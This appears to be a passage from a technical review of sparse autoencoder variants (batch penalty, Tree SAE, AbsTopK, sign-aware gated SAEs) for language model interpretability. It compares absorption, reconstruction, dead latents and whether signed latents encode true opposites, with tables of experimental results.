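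There may be no width at which an SAE finds the one correct set of concepts. Chanin and colleagues describe work on meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. One meta-SAE broke an "Einstein" latent into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". We would expect the last part if the "Einstein" latent had absorbed the "starts with E" feature. The example also shows that a latent with one obvious name can contain several concepts that other words share.

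### Penalising inconsistent latents

The batch penalty proposed by Jin and colleagues makes it costly to use similar latents for the same concept on different inputs. They tested it on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. They also tested OrtSAE, which penalises similar decoder directions. The table gives averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals:

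| Design | Absorption | Main latents per letter | Output preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.9615 |
| BatchTopK with batch penalty | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.9597 |

Output preservation measures how little the reconstruction changes the language model's output probabilities, on a scale where 1 means no change and 0 means as much change as setting the activation to zero.

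The batch penalty cut absorption by about two thirds without harming reconstruction. Its advantage over OrtSAE is less certain because the two methods' intervals overlap. Jin and colleagues claim that the batch penalty had the best absorption score in these repeated runs, but the Matryoshka SAE's score is lower, and therefore better. They prefer the batch penalty because it preserves the model's outputs better, although the difference from the Matryoshka SAE is only 0.003.

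The splitting results are much weaker. With 26 letters, an average of 1.10 main latents per letter means about 28.5 in total, and 1.04 means 27. The apparent improvement is one or two latents, and the intervals overlap. On Qwen3-8B, all four designs had the same split count. First letters are evidently a poor test of splitting at this width, perhaps because each letter has few natural subdivisions large enough to count.

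The penalty also reduced absorption in Llama-3-8B, from 0.147 to 0.041, compared with 0.035 for the Matryoshka SAE. Adding it to a TopK SAE lowered absorption from 0.268 to 0.075. In a test of removing spurious correlations, the penalty raised the BatchTopK score from 0.035 to 0.105, while the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.117. Even that best score is only about 12% of the possible improvement, so removing a small set of latents still left most of the unwanted concept in place.

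Jin and colleagues also tried a version that penalised all pairs of latents instead of each latent and its closest neighbour. Absorption fell further, to 0.026, but the average similarity between a latent and its closest neighbour rose from 0.10 to 0.57. A lower absorption score can therefore come with a more redundant dictionary.

The repeated runs indicate roughly how much scores vary by chance. For BatchTopK, the interval around the average extends about an eighth of the average in each direction, so a small difference between two SAEs trained once each is weak evidence that one design is better. Two runs with similar scores may also have learned different latents. For example, one might absorb "short" and the other "small". Suvorikova and colleagues' fractional matching, a form of optimal transport, can allow for such differences, but agreement between two learned dictionaries doesn't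 show that either is right.

Jin and colleagues did not try their penalty on a gated SAE. Applying it to the final activations could bring back shrinkage, because the gate's step function blocks the gradient and much of the penalty's effect would be on the magnitudes. Applying it to the gate's pre-activation, where gated SAEs already apply their L1 penalty, seems more promising.

### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

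A more direct way to stop a specific latent from silencing a general one is to forbid it. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, arrange latents in a tree and let a child fire only when its parent fires:

child's final activation = child's activation if the parent is active, otherwise 0

This is a hard gate, but another latent opens it, whereas in a gated SAE each latent's gate depends on its own match with the input. If "short" were a child of "starts with S" in the tree, the "short" latent could not fire while its parent stayed off, so full absorption between the two would be impossible. Partial absorption could still occur, because the parent might fire very weakly, and a latent elsewhere in the tree could absorb the concept.

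The training loss also requires each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the input, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. Because the right tree isn't known in advance, training periodically moves dead children to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly.

Cao and colleagues compared SAEs with about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, at L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs performed similarly on splitting and absorption, and both did better than TopK SAEs. Matching pursuit SAEs did worse than TopK on both measures. The Tree SAE also reconstructed activations better than the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, so keeping general concepts whole needn't reduce reconstruction accuracy. Its main weakness was that it had many dead latents, which made absorption look artificially low in the early SAEBench results.

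The tree can be misleading even when it works as designed. One parent latent responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". It was therefore active whenever a latent for political words fired, which made the political latent look like its child. Cao and colleagues propose checking that the parent's direction also helps to reconstruct the child's concept, which correctly rejects this pair. A latent that fires on every case of a concept may still not represent it, especially when some of those activations are weak.

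All the Tree SAEs in these experiments used TopK, so the experiments don't test a gated encoder. Cao and colleagues suggest replacing the strict parent–child rule with a soft gate, mainly to reduce dead latents. A child could then be partly active when its parent is off, which might help it learn but would also allow some absorption again.

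## Gates that join the two ends of an axis

In a standard or gated SAE, activations are never negative, so a latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but cannot subtract it. Suppose a model stores pressure along one direction d, with 2d for "pressure too high", −2d for "pressure too low" and 0 for normal pressure. The SAE needs one latent with direction d and another with direction −d, unless its constant offset already contains −2d. In that case a single latent could cover both ends, but it would have to fire on every normal reading to cancel the offset.

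This division comes from the range of values a latent can output, unlike absorption or a split by subtopic. The two latents never fire together, as in the earlier base64 split, so the only downside is an extra dictionary entry.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that non-negative SAEs fragment many concepts in this way. Their AbsTopK SAE keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. If four latents have values of 2.1, −3.0, 0.4 and −0.2 and k is 2, a TopK SAE keeps 2.1 and 0.4, while an AbsTopK SAE keeps 2.1 and −3.0. In one example, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", and a single latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They also mention putting a threshold on each side of zero, but leave this for future work.

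### A gate with three outputs

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by a team at Amazon Web Services, takes up that idea. For each latent, the gate outputs +1, −1 or 0:

t = d · (x − b_dec)

u = αt + β

gate = +1 if u > δ₊, −1 if u < −δ₋, otherwise 0

Here t measures how far the input extends along the latent's direction d, and u is the gate's pre-activation. The scale α is always positive. The thresholds δ₊ and δ₋ mark the edges of a dead zone in which the latent stays off. The activation is then

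f = ReLU(g₊t + b_mag) if the gate is +1

f = −ReLU(−g₋t + b_mag) if the gate is −1

f = 0 if the gate is 0

With scales of 1, biases of 0 and both thresholds at 1, inputs with t = 2.5, 0.6 and −1.8 give activations of 2.5, 0 and −1.8. The latent adds its direction in the first case and subtracts it in the third.

The encoder has no separate pattern because t uses the decoder's direction. This rules out the exact absorbed solution worked out earlier, which needs an encoder pattern that differs from the decoder direction. However, the team did not measure absorption.

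The training loss closely follows the ordinary gated loss. Let h₊ = ReLU(u − δ₊) and h₋ = ReLU(−u − δ₋), which measure how far u lies beyond each edge of the dead zone. Then

loss = ‖x − x̂(f)‖² + λ‖h₊ + h₋‖₁ + λ_aux‖x − x̂_frozen(h₊ − h₋)‖²

The three terms work as before, except that the penalty now pushes u towards the dead zone from either side. The team stops the last two terms from changing the decoder directions, so the sparsity penalty acts only on the gate's few numbers.

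A second threshold does not expand what a latent can represent. For example, thresholds of 1.5 and 0.5 with β = 0 open the gate on exactly the same inputs as two thresholds of 1 with β = −0.5. Separate scales for the two signs also made almost no difference in the team's tests, so the team recommends a simpler version with one threshold and one scale per latent.

### How many latents signs could save

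Suppose a non-negative SAE has one latent for each of H features, and a share p of those features come in exactly opposite pairs. A signed SAE needs one latent per pair and one for each remaining feature:

(1 − p)H + pH/2 = H(1 − p/2)

With 32,768 features, the SAE needs about 31,130 latents if p is 10% and 16,384 if p is 100%. A two-sided latent has up to three extra learned parameters, but each latent eliminated removes a direction with 2,048 entries in the models the team studied. The design therefore uses fewer parameters once p exceeds about 0.3%, or 0.1% for the simpler version.

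This assumes that training joins the pairs. To check, the team generated data with 128 signed axes in 512 dimensions. Each axis was active on 5% of inputs and positive in 70% of those cases, and the strengths followed a different distribution for each sign. For each axis, they calculated the factor, ideally 1, by which the recovered strength must be multiplied to match the true strength.

| Design | Latents | Reconstruction error | Factor, positive end | Factor, negative end |
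|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 128 | 0.0130 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Gated | 256 | 0.0100 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Signed, with shrinkage | 128 | 0.0111 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| Sign-aware gated | 128 | 0.0100 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

With 128 latents, the ordinary gated SAE fails on the negative ends. With 256, it can give each axis a pair of latents, and the sign-aware SAE matches it with 128. The third design also has signed latents, but its strengths come out about 20% too small. In this test, signed activations join the two ends, and the gate keeps their strengths accurate.

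Gates join the two ends of an axis less reliably when many axes share few dimensions. In another test, the team placed 16 opposite pairs in a two-dimensional plane. When two or more pairs were active at once, fewer than 5% of the pairs had both ends in a single latent. Two dimensions are an extreme case, but real activation vectors also combine many concepts, and the team does not claim that the clean result extends to them.

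A third test, the closest to the pressure example, simulates 1,024 sensors and measures how often an SAE detects unusually high or low values at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The sign-aware SAE detected more than 99% of deviations along directions taken from another sign-aware SAE. When a single sensor deviated, it detected only 1–2%, about what false alarms alone would produce. A signed latent can represent both "too high" and "too low", but only for an axis the SAE has learned.

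### Half-width SAEs on language models

The team then compared sign-aware and ordinary gated SAEs on the MLP output, attention output and residual stream of a middle layer in Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The activations for these six cases came from 250,000 text sequences per model. For each design, the team trained SAEs with eight sparsity penalties and three random seeds.

In the main comparison, the sign-aware SAE has 16,384 latents and the gated SAE has 32,768. The table shows the sign-aware SAE's score minus the gated SAE's at an L0 of 64. R² is the share of activation variance that the SAE explains, and the dead share is the fraction of dead latents.

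| Case | R², gated SAE twice as wide | Dead share, gated SAE twice as wide | R², same width | Dead share, same width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP | +0.016 | −0.735 | +0.017 | −0.476 |
| Pythia, attention | −0.008 | −0.349 | −0.008 | −0.262 |
| Pythia, residual | +0.0005 | −0.543 | +0.0001 | −0.019 |
| SmolLM3, MLP | +0.022 | −0.820 | +0.013 | −0.518 |
| SmolLM3, attention | −0.007 | −0.622 | −0.006 | −0.568 |
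| SmolLM3, residual | −0.001 | −0.413 | −0.002 | +0.102 |

In three of the six cases (both MLP outputs and Pythia's residual stream), the half-width SAE's average curve was at least as good as the wider gated SAE's on both measures at every L0 the two shared. In the other three, the gated SAE explained more variance at some L0 values, by at most 0.025. The averages are over three seeds, and the team does not claim statistical significance at each point.

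Although the sign-aware SAE was half as wide as the gated SAE, it had almost twice as many working latents on Pythia's MLP output. There, 74% of the gated SAE's latents were dead, which left about 8,600, while nearly all of the sign-aware SAE's 16,384 were alive. A similar calculation gives the sign-aware SAE more working latents in five of the six cases and about the same number in the sixth. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the sign-aware SAE wastes fewer latents, not that each latent replaced a pair. By the formula above, half the width would be enough only if every feature had an opposite.

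The training settings differed too. The team tuned the sign-aware SAE's starting thresholds for each case and kept them fixed for the first 18% of training, while the gated SAE had a much shorter warm-up.

### Ablations and a training collapse

The team tested variants with 32,768 latents on Pythia's MLP output, again at an L0 of 64 where possible:

| Design | R² | Dead share |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-aware gated | 0.741 | 0.8% |
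| One scale for both signs | 0.742 | 0.9% |
| Thresholds starting at 0.001 | 0.715 | 27% |
| AbsTopK selection with gated magnitudes | 0.724 | 41% |
| Ordinary gated | 0.711 | 74% |
| AbsTopK | 0.666 | 0% |
| No auxiliary term (L0 of about 2) | 0.353 | 98% |

The auxiliary term is essential. Without it, the SAE used about two latents per input regardless of the sparsity penalty. Starting the thresholds near zero also caused problems, leaving many latents dead at this site.

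At full width and an L0 of 64, the design's average R² on SmolLM3's residual stream was −0.006, no better than always predicting the mean activation, while every other design exceeded 0.99. In the worst run, R² fell to about −4.3. The half-width SAE did not have this problem, but width was not the cause.

The collapse typically began within a few steps of the thresholds starting to train. The half-width SAE had an extra setting that reset a dead latent's thresholds whenever training revived the latent, and the full-width SAE did not. Earlier half-width runs without resets had also become unstable, whereas all 48 complete half-width runs with resets stayed stable. Two shorter sets of full-width runs with resets did not collapse either, although reconstruction got worse in 4 of the 16 runs. The team now recommends resets.

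### Whether the two sides are opposites

Many latents had both positive and negative activations. In the half-width SAEs, between 8% and 77% fired often enough with each sign for the team to measure their strengths on both sides. But a latent can be positive on one topic and negative on another even if the topics aren't opposites. For example, one latent in Pythia's attention output was positive in sentences about an education-reform group and negative in text about media owned by Rupert Murdoch.

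To find out how often the two sides are opposites, the team sampled 25 two-sided latents from each of the six half-width SAEs and used two language models as judges. For each side of a latent, the models received 12 passages without labels or activation strengths. Eight were among the strongest examples, and four were chosen at random from the rest. The models described each side and then classified the relation between the two.

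The judges reached a consensus on 135 latents and found a coherent opposition in only 2 of them (1.5%, 95% interval 0 to 4.7%). They found none among 30 random pairings of sides from different latents, a difference well within chance. They classed 64% of the sign-aware latents and 65% of the random pairings as unrelated features sharing a latent. One of the few real oppositions was between concrete, countable nouns and abstract plural nouns.

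The judges agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the researchers split passages from the same side into two groups, the judges saw a relation in only 75% of cases. Both judges could at least partly interpret both sides of only 36% of the latents, so they could have missed some subtle axes. But they correctly identified all four clear opposites that the researchers included as a check, and their errors seem unlikely to have hidden many obvious axes.

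The interventions gave a much more positive result. For 146 of the sampled latents, the team edited the activation vector to set the latent to each of seven values, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and recorded how the language model's next-token probabilities changed. The score compares the changes at the two extremes. It is 1 if they are exact opposites and −1 if they are the same.

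| What the team changed | Average score |
|---|---|
| One sign-aware latent, Pythia-1B | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| One sign-aware latent, SmolLM3-3B | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| One AbsTopK latent | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Two nearly opposite latents from a gated SAE | −0.38 to −0.71 |
| A random direction, with an edit of the same size | −0.35 to −0.49 |

Pushing forwards and backwards along the signed latents moved the model's predictions in opposite ways, whereas pushing either way along a random direction disturbed the model in similar ways. Very small pushes forwards and backwards along any direction have opposite effects on a smooth function, but the results for random directions show that these edits were too large for that to explain the opposite effects of the signed latents.

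The gated pairs' low scores suggest that the pairs were not two halves of one axis. If the two directions in a pair had been exactly opposite, activating one latent would have been the same kind of edit as making the other negative, and the scores should have been high. The low scores therefore don't show that a signed latent controls an axis better than a true pair would. They also raise the possibility that non-negative SAEs contain fewer true pairs than the argument against these SAEs assumes.

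An axis can affect a model's output in both directions even if its two ends don't have opposite meanings. Subtracting a basketball direction may make basketball words less likely, just as adding it makes them more likely. But tax law isn't the opposite of basketball just because the same latent is negative on texts about tax law.

### Why unrelated features share a latent

Human ideas of opposition play no part in the training loss. The paper works out the cost of sharing for two features that are equally common, never occur together and have directions of length 1. If the cosine similarity between those directions is c, and c is zero or negative, the best shared latent leaves an average squared error of

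(1 + c)/2

Exactly opposite directions (c = −1) share a latent with zero error. The error is 0.25 at c = −0.5 and 0.5 for perpendicular directions.

If the SAE has only one latent for the two features, a non-negative latent can represent one perfectly but must ignore the other, for an average error of 0.5. Sharing the latent is better whenever c is below zero, even if the directions are only slightly opposed. This additional calculation shows how a shortage of latents can lead an SAE to combine unrelated features. Exact opposites fit best, but there may be few such pairs.

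Such sharing saves capacity because one dictionary entry serves two features. An observer still has to label each sign separately, just as with two separate latents. Ignoring the sign makes the latent harder to interpret, because it then appears to respond to a mixture of basketball and tax law. To show that signed latents join concepts, researchers would have to start with known axes, such as positive and negative sentiment, and check whether both ends use the same latent.

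### Signed latents without a gate

Comparison with AbsTopK helps show how much the gate contributes. On MLP outputs and residual streams, essentially all AbsTopK latents were active enough on both sides to measure, far more than in the sign-aware SAE. But the judges classed 59% of the AbsTopK latents they saw as pairing unrelated features, so using both signs more often did not make the pairings much more meaningful. The intervention scores were also similar, so the ability to push a model both ways seems to come from signed activations rather than the gate.

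The gate seems to help reconstruction, since the sign-aware SAE had a higher R² than AbsTopK in the ablation tests. However, AbsTopK had a separate encoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on four language models, at two layers of each, and reported better reconstruction in most cases. AbsTopK had less absorption than TopK at six of the eight layers, the same at one and more at one. Most of these differences were 0.02 or 0.03, too small to mean much without repeated runs. AbsTopK removed spurious correlations better than TopK at all eight layers. One would expect this if a single latent held both ends of gender, because setting it to zero would remove both.

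*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) tested AbsTopK independently, with less favourable results. On synthetic data in which every concept could be positive or negative, AbsTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK (0.318 against 0.447). However, its error was higher on activations from Pythia-160M (0.177 against 0.166) and on DINOv2, an image model. AbsTopK did learn more consistent dictionaries. Matched directions from separate training runs on Pythia had an average cosine similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for TopK.

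AbsTopK also did worse than TopK at removing spurious correlations on Pythia, scoring 0.330 against 0.381. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the test may favour TopK, because zero in a TopK SAE clearly means that a concept is absent. On a signed axis, zero is the midpoint between two ends. They also suggest that differences in training may explain why their reconstruction results disagree with those of Zhu and colleagues. Another possibility is that language models have relatively few signed axes, whereas the synthetic data contained them by construction. The blinded audit is consistent with this explanation, although it examined different models and SAEs.
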